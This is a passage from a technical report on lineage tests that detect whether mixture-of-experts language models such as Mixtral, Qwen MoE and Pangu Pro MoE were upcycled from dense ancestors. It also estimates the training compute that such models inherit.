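### Testing Mistral 7B as the ancestor

If Mixtral's experts drifted independently from Mistral 7B, sibling similarity should be the square of source similarity, or 0.36 for a source similarity of 0.6. Lo and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.4, with an average of around 0.3. This is close to the prediction, and the gap could come from rounding, since a source similarity of 0.55 would predict 0.30. There is no sign of much common drift, which would have raised sibling similarity above 0.36.

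The two figures also help test whether Mistral 7B is the ancestor or only a close relative. If Mistral had copied an earlier checkpoint to create the experts, then trained the dense model further to produce Mistral 7B, the later training would have made Mistral 7B less similar to every expert without changing how similar the experts are to each other. If Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.8 to the checkpoint, for example, a sibling similarity of 0.3 would imply a source similarity of only 0.44.

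A shared random initialization would have a similar effect. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025) could still detect a relationship between small models that started from the same random seed and then trained on different data. But if Mistral 7B and all eight experts had moved independently from the same random weights, the experts' similarity to Mistral 7B would be below 0.55, the square root of their similarity to one another. The measured similarity is about 0.6. The measurements fit best if the experts started from Mistral 7B or a checkpoint very close to it, but they cannot distinguish the final model from a late checkpoint.

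Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it does not show which model came first. If someone had built a dense model by averaging eight experts whose similarity to one another was 0.3, it would have a similarity of 0.62 to each of them, almost exactly what Lo and colleagues measured. The release dates make this unlikely, because Mistral published the dense model first.

One could also average Mixtral's eight experts in each layer and compare the result with Mistral 7B. If the experts drifted independently, the expected similarity is 0.90. A much lower value would reveal common drift, which the published ranges are too coarse to show.

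### Drift or partial re-initialization

A mean source similarity of 0.6 could come from even drift, from redrawing 40% of the neurons in each expert, or from a mixture of the two. For example, if the developer redrew 25% of the neurons and the rest drifted to a similarity of 0.8, the mean would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Sibling similarity would be about 0.36 in each case, so it cannot distinguish them.

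A histogram of each neuron's similarity to its counterpart in Mistral 7B would separate these cases.

| History of the expert | Expected histogram |
|---|---|
| All neurons drifted evenly | One peak at 0.6 |
| 40% of neurons redrawn, the rest unchanged | 40% near 0 and 60% near 1 |
| 25% of neurons redrawn, the rest drifted | 25% near 0 and 75% near 0.8 |

A recipe that redraws individual weights would also give a single peak. The inspector could detect it only by plotting each of the expert's weights against the corresponding weight in Mistral 7B. Unchanged weights would lie on a line and redrawn ones would form a cloud around it, although enough drift would make the two groups hard to tell apart.

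Lo and colleagues did not publish such a histogram, but their matching results are evidence against Mistral having redrawn a large share of the neurons. If Mistral had redrawn 40% of each expert at random, two experts would have only 36% of their neurons in common. The algorithm would have matched the other 64% to unrelated neurons, with similarities of about 0.06. Matching would have raised the similarity between sibling experts by about 0.04, with a τ of about 0.28. The actual increase was on the order of 0.001, and τ was 0.75.

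Uneven drift is the most likely explanation. About a fifth of the neurons seem to have changed so much that an unrelated neuron matches them slightly better than their true counterpart. These neurons may also have small weights, so that moving them would have little effect on the total similarity. Either way, matching would barely raise the similarity, as Lo and colleagues found. Perfectly even drift doesn't fit, because if every neuron had a similarity of 0.3 to its counterpart, hardly any unrelated neuron would match it better, and τ would be close to 1.

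Lo and colleagues conjecture that Mistral upcycled Mixtral from Mistral 7B. The evidence that Mixtral inherited weights is very strong, since unrelated models don't have similarities near 0.6 with most neurons in matching positions. The evidence about the upcycling method is weaker. Mistral is unlikely to have reinitialized or shuffled many neurons, but the evidence doesn't rule out a little noise added to the copies.

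The length of further training is also uncertain. Mixtral's similarity is close to what He and colleagues measured after 110 billion tokens, but the number of tokens cannot be estimated from it, even roughly, without Mistral's learning rate and batch size.

### Models with a declared ancestor

Measuring how reliable the tests are requires models whose history is known. Nobody outside Mistral has confirmed Mixtral's history, so models with a declared ancestor are better. Early examples are Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, and MiniCPM-MoE, which MiniCPM's developers built from that small dense model. The published measurements on the two Qwen models are mostly of weights outside the experts.

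Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B comes from a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compares the spread of the attention weights in each layer and finds similar patterns in both models. Ruichong Zhang compared the weights themselves and found that those in the embeddings and attention blocks were still in the dense model's order, with no sign that Alibaba had rearranged or selected entries of the token vector before upcycling. An inspector can therefore compare the experts' neurons with the dense model's without aligning the token vectors first. Neither result shows how much of the dense model remains in the experts.

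*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compares the feed-forward weights of Qwen2-57B-A14B with those of Qwen2.5-14B, which is not its ancestor. The spread of the weights varied from layer to layer in clearly different ways in the two models. This is a useful negative control because it shows that two models from one company do not automatically match. A test of the declared ancestry would have to compare the experts with Qwen2-7B neuron by neuron, since Alibaba shuffled the neurons and randomly reinitialized half of the parameters.

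MiniCPM-MoE should be the easiest of the three to test. Its developers copied whole feed-forward networks, so an inspector could start by comparing weights at matching positions. Measuring the experts' similarity to their source, and reporting it with the training settings, would add a second point to the drift measurements of He and colleagues.

*Marco-MoE* is a more recent test case, with fine-grained experts cut from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Its developers scale up the expert weights, as He and colleagues did. In a 100-billion-token experiment with a 17-billion-weight model, the scaling reduced sudden jumps in the training error but hardly changed the final error. An inspector who compares standard deviations or vector lengths instead of cosine similarities has to correct for the scaling, or an inherited slice will look different from its source.

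### Newer models and the Pangu Pro MoE dispute

Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parentage. Outside researchers have tested some of the newer MoE models. Ruichong Zhang compared Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier MoE model with a similar architecture. Zhang found no significant relationship between their weights, so the similar architecture did not produce a false match.

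The best-known dispute concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model with 72 billion weights. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, by a group called HonestAGI, argued that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of four attention matrices in every layer and correlated the resulting curves between models. The average correlation was 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Reuters (2025) reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* that the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Critics objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish copying. This is reasonable, because a standard deviation reduces a matrix with millions of weights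 to a single number, and unrelated matrices can have the same one. In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang published a more direct test, which used 101,486 tokens that the two models have in common to align the entries of their token vectors. The entries corresponded almost one to one, and the attention weights and shared expert also matched closely. Zhang calculated a probability below 10^−3,000,000 that unrelated models would match so well, and concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights. Numerical errors could make the true probability much larger, as Zhang acknowledges, but it would still be tiny. This is far stronger evidence than the correlation, because it depends on matches between thousands of individual vector entries. Zhang's test does not measure how similar the routed experts are to Qwen's feed-forward networks, so there is no figure for Pangu comparable to Mixtral's 0.6.

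## How well whole-model lineage tests recognize upcycled models

Most lineage tests leave out the routed experts, as Ruichong Zhang's analysis of Pangu Pro MoE did. They compare embeddings and attention weights, which upcycling normally copies unchanged from the dense model. Experts are harder to compare because they have no simple counterpart in the dense model if the developer sliced, shuffled or partly reinitialized them. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) generalized the Pangu analysis into a method called MDIR. Aligning the feed-forward neurons is an optional last step, which they say requires a lot of computation.

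A match outside the experts shows that a model descends from another, but not that its experts are copies. A developer could keep a dense model's embeddings and attention, fill every expert with random weights and train the result. A lineage test would correctly detect a relationship, even though no expert came from the dense model. Conversely, a model with copied experts should normally match its ancestor elsewhere too, because copied experts work only if each entry of the token vector represents the same thing as it did in the ancestor.

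### How AWM compares two models

Some of the researchers behind HuRef later developed a test called AWM (Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint). Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, compare the query and key matrices, the two attention matrices that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain and keep only their rows in the two embedding tables. Each column now holds one entry of the token vector for all the shared tokens.
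2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other.
3. Solve a linear assignment problem to pair the columns so that the total absolute similarity is greatest. If a matched pair has a negative similarity, record a flipped sign.
4. Apply this order and these signs to the query and key matrices of one model.
5. Compare the matrices layer by layer with centered kernel alignment, and average the absolute values over all layers.

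If the models have different numbers of layers, another assignment pairs the layers first.

Centered kernel alignment compares WᵀW for the two matrices after centering, similar to the Gram matrix comparison used earlier for experts. This product does not change if someone rotates the queries and keys, which can be done without affecting the attention scores. AWM's unbiased version also corrects for the diagonal by setting it to zero. Without this correction, the average margin between upcycled pairs and unrelated pairs fell from 292 standard deviations to 15.

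The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and about 100 shared tokens are enough.

### Results for ten upcycled pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten of which were upcycled, and 90 unrelated pairs. On a scale where identical models score 1, unrelated pairs averaged about 0.004 and never exceeded 0.015. Each Z-score below is the number of standard deviations between a pair's similarity and the unrelated average. The similarities are calculated from the Z-scores, based on a nearly identical pair having a Z-score of 355.

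| Upcycled model | Ancestor tested | AWM Z-score | AWM similarity | HuRef Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE, three versions with and without fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B | 326 to 332 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 22 to 25 |
| LLaMA-MoE v2 | Llama 3 8B | 332 | 0.94 | 43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | Mistral 7B | 239 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen-1.8B | 173 | 0.49 | 4 |
| MiniCPM-MoE | MiniCPM-2B | 150 | 0.42 | 11 |

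Even the weakest match scored 0.42, almost 30 times the highest score of any unrelated pair. But the Z-scores can't be reliably converted into probabilities, because the highest-scoring unrelated pair, two versions of OpenLLaMA, was about four standard deviations above the average. That would be surprising among 90 pairs if the scores followed a normal distribution.

The ten pairs are less varied than they seem. Seven come from the LLaMA-MoE project, which divides a dense network among the experts without duplicating it. Three of those seven are fine-tuned versions of three others and have the same Z-scores as the originals. The three models that appear to contain duplicated networks have the three lowest scores. One of them is Mixtral, whose ancestry Mistral has not confirmed, so its label as a related pair is based on similar evidence from the weights.

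Ten successes in ten independent trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above 74%. Counting only the five different ancestors lowers that bound to 55%, and counting only the three models with duplicated networks lowers it to 37%. The test set is too small to establish that the true rate is close to 100%, though it may well be.

If weights have drifted evenly, kernel alignment is roughly the square of cosine similarity, so Mixtral's 0.67 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.82 for the query and key matrices, compared with about 0.6 for its experts. Mixtral's attention weights may therefore have changed less than its experts, although strong directions shared by both models could inflate the estimate. Either way, a whole-model score isn't a reliable estimate of expert similarity.

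AWM also recognized a dense model that had received far more training than the models in the controlled upcycling runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, still had a Z-score of 135, or a similarity of about 0.38. Descent may therefore remain detectable in the attention weights after the similarity between experts has become hard to measure, but no upcycled model in the test set was known to have been trained for that long.

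### Other tests on the same pairs

Zeng and colleagues ran four other methods on the same pairs. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen upcycled pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | What it compares | AUC | Upcycled pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Query and key matrices after alignment | 1.000 | 100% |
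| HuRef | Products of weight matrices that reordering does not change | 0.999 | 90% |
| *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* | Standard deviations of attention matrices by layer | 0.969 | 80% |
| PCS | All weights by cosine similarity | 0.791 | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activations on the same inputs | 0.508 | 0% |

One false positive among the 90 unrelated pairs is a rate above 1%, so the last column counts the upcycled pairs that scored higher than every unrelated pair. HuRef's highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.120. Its Z-score for Qwen1.5-MoE converts to a score of about 0.117, so Qwen1.5-MoE must be the upcycled pair that HuRef missed.

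REEF failed because unrelated models often have similar activations. Unrelated pairs had an average similarity above 0.4, and some scored above 0.95. PCS has trouble with upcycled models because upcycling changes the number and often the shape of the feed-forward matrices, so the two models' lists of weights no longer correspond.

Results also depend heavily on which pairs a benchmark contains. On LeaFBench, another collection of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein report detection rates of 99% for the standard-deviation method and 63% for REEF, at a 1% false-positive rate. Across all 150 of AWM's pairs, the same methods reached 75% and 30%. LeaFBench has no pruned or upscaled models, so it is a poor guide to performance on upcycled ones.

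### MDIR's bound on chance matches

MDIR gives a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as well by chance. It starts with the two models' embedding tables, restricted to shared tokens, and finds the n × n rotation matrix U that best turns one into the other, where n is the number of entries in a token vector. If one model inherited the other's token vectors, U is close to the identity matrix, or to a permutation matrix if the developer reordered the entries.

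MDIR then uses linear assignment to find the permutation P that fits U best. The trace c = Tr(PUᵀ) is the sum of the n entries of U that P selects, one from each row and column. It equals n for a perfect match.

The p-value follows in two steps. Suppose U is a completely random rotation, and consider one fixed permutation. Each row of U has length 1, so the squares of its entries average 1/n, and the sum of n selected entries has a variance of about 1. The trace is therefore approximately standard normal, and the probability that it exceeds a large value c falls roughly as exp(−c²/2). The normal approximation isn't reliable this far from the mean, but Zhang and Goldstein use large deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events, to obtain the same exponent for c up to n/2. Beyond n/2, the probability falls faster.

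The second step accounts for the search. MDIR picks the best of n! permutations, and the probability that at least one of them exceeds c is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. Therefore

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

up to smaller factors that the method ignores.

For Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, MDIR gave a p-value of 10^−361,049. If the token vectors have 2,048 entries, this p-value implies a trace c of about 1,300, which is 63% of the maximum possible. The natural logarithm of the p-value is about −831,300 and that of 2,048! is about 13,600, so c²/2 is about 844,900.

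MDIR also linked Qwen2-57B-A14B to Qwen2-7B, since Alibaba's shuffling and redrawing of the expert weights did not affect the embeddings.

### Why the extreme p-values are not literal probabilities

The calculation assumes that U is uniformly random for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when at least one embedding table consists of independent draws from a normal distribution, as in an untrained model. Trained embeddings have structure, such as differences between common and rare tokens, and two unrelated models may share some of it. Optimizers such as AdamW also scale updates separately for each weight, so training can treat some entries of the token vector differently from others. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully cover AdamW.

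Small errors in this assumption can change the p-value enormously. With 2,048 entries, the search for the best permutation should produce a trace of about 150 between unrelated models, even if U is random. The bound first drops below 1 at a trace of about 165, and at 170 the formula gives about 10^−381. If structure in trained embeddings raised the trace between two unrelated models from 150 to 170, MDIR would report overwhelming evidence that they are related.

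This doesn't seem to happen in practice. On LeaFBench, any threshold between 0.001 and 10^−125,105 classified the models correctly. Zhang and Goldstein also compared 25 other models with one another and found all the known relationships. But a few hundred comparisons without a false positive can only support a false positive rate below roughly 1%. They can't confirm a probability anywhere near as small as 10^−125,105, which is far lower than the chance of a mislabeled file.

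The trace is better evidence than the p-value. Qwen1.5-MoE's trace of 1,300 is almost nine times the value expected by chance, and a few unusual entries could not account for it, since each contributes at most 1. The conclusion that the two models are related therefore holds even if the p-value is wrong by a very large factor.

### Attempts to hide the match

Adding noise to a model's embeddings does little to hide its ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B. When the noise was as large as the weights, cosine similarity fell to 0.71, as the drift formula predicts. But the trace fell only from 1,024 to 1,022 in the smaller model and from 3,072 to 3,048 in the larger one, because independent noise mostly averages out over a large vocabulary. By then both models were useless, scoring close to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

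Further training can lower the trace much more than noise does. The trace between the embeddings of Qwen1.5-MoE and those of its ancestor is only 63% of the maximum, compared with over 99% in the noise experiment. Training changes the weights in systematic ways that do not average out over tokens.

A developer could also replace the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and train new embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its embeddings with a table of zeros for a different tokenizer, then trained the model on 12 billion tokens.

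| Training tokens | Trace | Entries matched correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 of 896 | Not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 of 896 | 10^−4,750 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 of 896 | 10^−11,813 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 of 896 | 10^−20,806 |

The match returned because the new embeddings had to work with the inherited attention and feed-forward weights, so training pushed them toward the old meaning of each entry. An upcycled model with a new tokenizer should behave similarly if its other weights come from the ancestor.

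In the first row, 110 entries were placed correctly, which is very strong evidence because a random order would place only about one correctly. The test did not detect this because multiplying by n! to account for every possible order weakens the result severely. An inspector should therefore also count the entries whose best match is in the same position, which works whenever the developer has not reordered them.

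Rotating the token vectors is a more serious threat. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each attention block and feed-forward network, which rescales the token vector to a standard length and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Zeng and colleagues argue that, because of these learned weights, a developer who wants to preserve the outputs can generally only reorder the entries, flip their signs or rescale them all. But if the developer first merged the learned weights into the matrices that follow, any rotation applied consistently throughout the model would preserve its outputs. Each new entry would then be a mixture of all the old ones, so there would be no order for AWM to recover.

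MDIR partly addresses this. If no permutation fits, it can compare the attention matrices using the estimated rotation U directly. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method could still miss other combinations of transformations.

### Models that share only a random seed

A match between two models does not prove that either inherited any training from the other. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models with 291 million weights each, using two random seeds (which set the starting weights) and two datasets, one with 12 billion tokens of general web text and the other with 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical text.

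MDIR clearly matched models with the same seed, even when they were trained on different datasets, but found no significant match between models with different seeds, even when they were trained on the same data. The attention matrices of those with different seeds did develop some similar block patterns, but their individual weights did not correspond. The experiment suggests that MDIR can distinguish shared weights from shared training data. MDIR therefore also counts two models as related when they share only their starting weights.

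Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, provide independent evidence that starting weights leave lasting traces. They gave untrained models random text and recorded the most likely next token. In one GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same token ranked first for 10% of the sequences. With another random seed, a different token ranked first most often. These biases persist through training, and the researchers use them to distinguish models that differ only in their seed.

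A lineage test based on embeddings could link a dense model and an MoE model that one company trained separately, even though the MoE model inherited no training from the dense one. If both models use the same seed, vocabulary and token-vector length, and the software draws the embeddings before the other weights, they may begin with identical embedding tables. Comparing the experts with the dense model and with each other would help to rule out upcycling.

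### Singular values in GhostSpec

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), avoids alignment by using singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Reordering or rotating the rows and columns of a matrix does not change these values.

GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix in each attention block by the key matrix and compares the singular values of the product. A developer could change the singular values of the separate matrices without affecting the model. For example, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged. Such changes cancel out in the product. GhostSpec does the same with the value and output matrices, which determine what information each attention block passes on. For each product, it keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to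 run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models. A separate algorithm pairs the layers if the models have different numbers of them.

GhostSpec recognized Camelidae-8x7B, an MoE model derived from Llama 2 7B. It gave Camelidae a similarity score of 0.9761, compared with 0.0000 for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and 0.5025 for OPT-6.7b. But this was an easy case, because Camelidae's developers differentiated its experts with small adapters instead of training full copies of the feed-forward network. GhostSpec gave the same score to a copy of Llama 2 whose weights had only been rescaled, so Camelidae's attention weights had hardly changed. The result is weak evidence that GhostSpec would recognize a model whose developer trained all the weights on hundreds of billions of tokens.

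Wang and colleagues chose each method's decision threshold using the same 55 pairs on which they measured its accuracy. This makes the comparison between methods reasonably fair, but the figures probably overstate how accurate the methods would be on new models.

They also tried the singular values of feed-forward matrices, which clearly separated fine-tuned models from unrelated ones. They still preferred attention matrices, partly because upcycling replaces the feed-forward networks with experts. But Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, found that feed-forward matrices distinguish independently trained models better than attention matrices do. Whole-model tests may therefore leave out some of the most informative weights. An inspector could compute the singular values of each expert without matching neurons first. This would work best for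 experts copied whole, since slicing an expert or reinitializing its neurons changes its singular values.

### False positives between models from one developer

Models can have similar singular values without inheriting weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and distinguished between independent origin, the same series and a common base model. Models in the same series have similar designs and training procedures but differ in size. The largest singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B followed almost the same curve, while those of Llama 3.1 8B were clearly different.

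Chen and colleagues treat this as useful information because it can reveal who built a model. But it could also cause false positives in a test for upcycling. A company that trains an MoE model from random weights will often use much the same data and settings as for its earlier dense models. The MoE model's singular values may then be similar to those of a dense model even though neither model was derived from the other.

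AWM scored same-series pairs about as low as independent pairs. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a test to recognize all three cases, but it is an advantage for detecting inherited weights. The standard-deviation method used in the Pangu dispute did worse for that purpose because it scored some same-series pairs higher than independent ones, with considerable overlap between the groups.

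The 90 unrelated pairs in the AWM study hardly test this risk. They combine only 20 dense models, mostly from different developers, and none compares an MoE model with a dense model of similar design. Even if the pairs were independent, 90 results without an error would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3%. A better test would compare MoE models known to have started from random weights with dense models from the same companies.

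LineageBench, the benchmark that Bin Adil and Aamir published with modelDNA in July 2026, gives more weight to false accusations. It uses models with parents documented by their developers. modelDNA reports a match only if its estimated probability is at least 0.90, and it calls the evidence suggestive but inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90. It correctly identified the parents of all 13 scored models and made no false accusations in 107 unrelated comparisons. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

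None of those 13 models is an upcycled MoE model, so these rates may not apply to upcycled models. The tool also has difficulty with changes in architecture. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by stacking layers of Mistral 7B, because the two models have different numbers of layers. MDIR identified Mistral as the ancestor and showed that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. When modelDNA cannot compute a signal, for instance when two matrices differ in shape, it uses the average for unrelated models instead. This protects developers from false accusations but could make it harder to recognize an upcycled model whose experts have new shapes.

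### The need for a candidate ancestor

Like source similarity, all these tests need a candidate ancestor's weights or a stored fingerprint of them. The modelDNA database covers 37 base models. A model upcycled from an unreleased internal model will not match any of them, except perhaps through an earlier common ancestor. The inspector may then be able to use only sibling similarity.

Searching a large database also increases the risk of a false match. If each comparison had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, comparing one new model with 37 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 31% of the time. Screening many candidates therefore requires a stricter threshold than testing one suspected match.

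A correct match may not identify the exact ancestor. Zeng and colleagues list Qwen-1.8B as the ancestor of Qwen1.5-MoE, while Zhang and Goldstein list Qwen1.5-1.8B. Each group's test found a very strong match with the ancestor it listed. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR cannot identify the closest of several related models. An inspector should therefore test every available version and checkpoint in a family, then compare the experts with the best candidates. If the developer reordered the entries of the token vector, the inspector also needs the order found by AWM or MDIR to put the experts' rows and columns in the ancestor's order before matching them neuron by neuron.

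## How much training compute an upcycled model inherits

A lineage test can identify a model's ancestor. To estimate training compute, the inspector also needs to know the ancestor's size, how many tokens it had processed when the developer copied it, and how many the MoE model processed afterwards.

### Adding up the two stages

Training compute is usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication or addition). The standard estimate for a dense model with N weights and D training tokens is

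C ≈ 6 · N · D

Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Computing the gradients takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

In an MoE model, experts that the router doesn't pick do no work on a token, so N is the number of active weights. In the notation of *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, this is

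P_active = P_always + K · P_expert

P_always is the number of weights that every token uses, such as those in attention, embeddings, the router and any shared experts. P_expert is the size of one routed expert, and K is the number of routed experts chosen per token. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model with 6.9 billion weights, uses this method. About 1 billion of those weights are active per token, and the model trained on 5 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

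An upcycled model has two stages:

C ≈ 6 · N_dense · D₁ + 6 · P_active · D₂

D₁ is the number of tokens the ancestor had processed when the developer copied it, and D₂ is the number the MoE model processed afterwards. The first term does not include the number of copies because the developer trained the ancestor only once.

### Qwen2-57B-A14B: nearly half inherited

Yang and colleagues report the layer dimensions of both Qwen2-7B and the MoE model that Alibaba made from it, which is enough to calculate the active weights directly. In each MoE layer, a token uses eight routed and eight shared experts with 2,560 neurons each, for a total of 40,960 neurons, compared with 18,944 in each layer of the dense model.

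| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-57B-A14B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.82 billion | 0.82 billion |
| Feed-forward weights used per token | 5.70 billion | 12.33 billion |
| Embeddings and output layer | 1.09 billion | 1.09 billion |
| Total used per token | 7.61 billion | 14.25 billion |
| Training tokens in this stage | 7 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| Compute in this stage | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

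The total is 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and leaving out the ancestor's compute undercounts it by 45%. This mistake is easy to make because the table of model configurations in the Qwen2 report lists 7 trillion "trained tokens" for the dense model and 4.5 trillion for the MoE model. Only the text explains that the 4.5 trillion were additional.

The estimate is approximate, but the following corrections don't change the inherited share much. Yang and colleagues give the dense model's training data only as "over 7 trillion tokens". The estimate includes the input embedding table, although looking up a token there takes almost no arithmetic, and leaving the table out lowers the total to 6.7 × 10^23. The formula also ignores the work of comparing tokens in attention, which adds about 6% for the dense model with texts of 4,096 tokens, and more in the final phase of training, when Alibaba used texts of up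 to 32,768 tokens.

Alibaba also randomly reinitialized half of the experts' parameters before further training. This does not reduce the model's total training compute, because the operations that produced the discarded values still took place.

### Llama 3 8B: almost everything inherited

At the other extreme, Vavre, He and colleagues (2024), in *Llama 3 Meets MoE*, upcycled Meta's Llama 3 8B to eight experts per layer, of which each token uses two. The new model has 34.4 billion weights, 11.8 billion of them active, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens, using about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Meta trained the dense model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the MoE model inherited 99% of its total training compute.

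GPU time provides a rough check on the formula's estimate. Vavre and colleagues used 11,000 GPU hours at about 390 trillion operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is twice that estimate, perhaps because of attention computation and time lost to interruptions, but the inherited share would still be 98%.

Counting only the second stage would underestimate total training compute by a factor of about 100 for this model, but by less than a factor of two for Qwen2-57B-A14B. No fixed correction for upcycling would work, so the inspector needs the token counts for both stages.

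### What inherited dense compute is worth

The sums above give raw compute, which is all the operations used to train a model and its ancestor. From-scratch-equivalent compute is the amount needed to train the same MoE architecture from random weights to the same quality. It is a better guide to how capable the model is, and for an upcycled model it is usually much lower than raw compute.

An upcycled model may inherit less than the full training compute of its dense parent, partly because dense training is less efficient than MoE training. *OLMoE* compares a dense model and an MoE model that each have 1.3 billion active weights and were trained on the same data. The MoE model matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and therefore a third of the FLOP. It took half the time rather than a third because it processed fewer tokens per second. So 3 FLOP of dense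 training may be worth only about 1 FLOP of MoE training when the dense weights are copied into the MoE model.

The other reason is that identical experts take time to become different, and the upcycled model's head start shrinks in the meantime. In another *OLMoE* experiment, the developers upcycled OLMo-1B, a dense model with about a billion weights, after 2 trillion tokens of training. They trained the result on 610 billion more tokens and compared it with an MoE model of the same design trained from random weights. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after about 600 billion.

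When the two models drew level, both had received the same amount of MoE training, but the upcycled one had also been trained on 2 trillion tokens as a dense model. *OLMoE* describes this as catching up with 25% of the dense model's compute, but 25% is the ratio of the token counts. Each MoE token takes about 1.75 times as much compute as a dense one because two full-size experts are active, so the share in FLOP is about 44%. The upcycled model had therefore used 3.3 times as much compute in total as the other model, and the inherited part no longer gave it any advantage in quality.

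This is one comparison at a small scale, and it conflicts with the 120% that Komatsuzaki and colleagues found. *OLMoE* points to differences in architecture and routing, and to the unusually long training of OLMo-1B, which may have left little room for further exploration. The developers also disliked being tied to OLMo-1B's design, which lacked a normalization step in its attention blocks and initialized its weights from a distribution that made training less stable. They planned to train their main model on 5 trillion tokens and chose to start from random weights.

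Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. If a dense model already exists, they treat its training as a sunk cost. They then recommend upcycling if the MoE's training budget is much smaller than the dense model's was, and training from scratch if it is at least twice as large. If no dense model exists, they count the cumulative cost of both stages and advise against training a dense model just to upcycle it.

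### A scaling law for upcycling

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* provides a formula for how the two stages combine. It comes from experiments with dense models of up to 1 billion weights and MoE models of up to 7 billion. For a fixed architecture, the error L after D₁ dense tokens and D₂ MoE tokens is

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B · N₁^(−β) + E

N₁ is the number of non-embedding weights in the dense model, and E is the error that no amount of training would remove. The fitted exponents for models with eight experts, two of them active, are α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.0008 and β = 0.112.

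The term α₃ log D₁ is the interaction between the two stages. More dense training lowers the error at the start through D₁^(−α₁), but it also makes the exponent of D₂ smaller, so each further token of MoE training helps less. Ten times as much MoE training shrinks the first term of the formula by 14.6% after 1 billion dense tokens and by 13.9% after 100 billion. This difference is small, but including the interaction improves the fit. In a separate test with a 0.1-billion-weight dense model, it cut the prediction error on held-out results from 0.0095 to 0.0031 for this architecture.

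The paper also fits a law for MoE models trained from scratch, so the two can be compared. One of its upcycled models came from a dense model with about 1.1 billion weights, trained on 74 billion tokens. The table shows how the upcycled model's raw and from-scratch-equivalent compute change with further training, as calculated from the published fits.

| Tokens after upcycling | Compute after upcycling | Raw total | From-scratch equivalent |
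|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10^20 | 6.0 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| 37 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 9.0 × 10^20 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| 74 billion | 8.4 × 10^20 | 13.3 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^20 |

After 10 billion tokens, the dense stage is still equivalent to about 0.6 × 10^20 FLOP of MoE training, an eighth of the compute it used. By 37 billion tokens it provides no benefit, and after 74 billion the model is worse than one trained from scratch with the same MoE compute. These numbers could easily be off by 20%, since small errors in the fitted curves greatly change the equivalent number of tokens.

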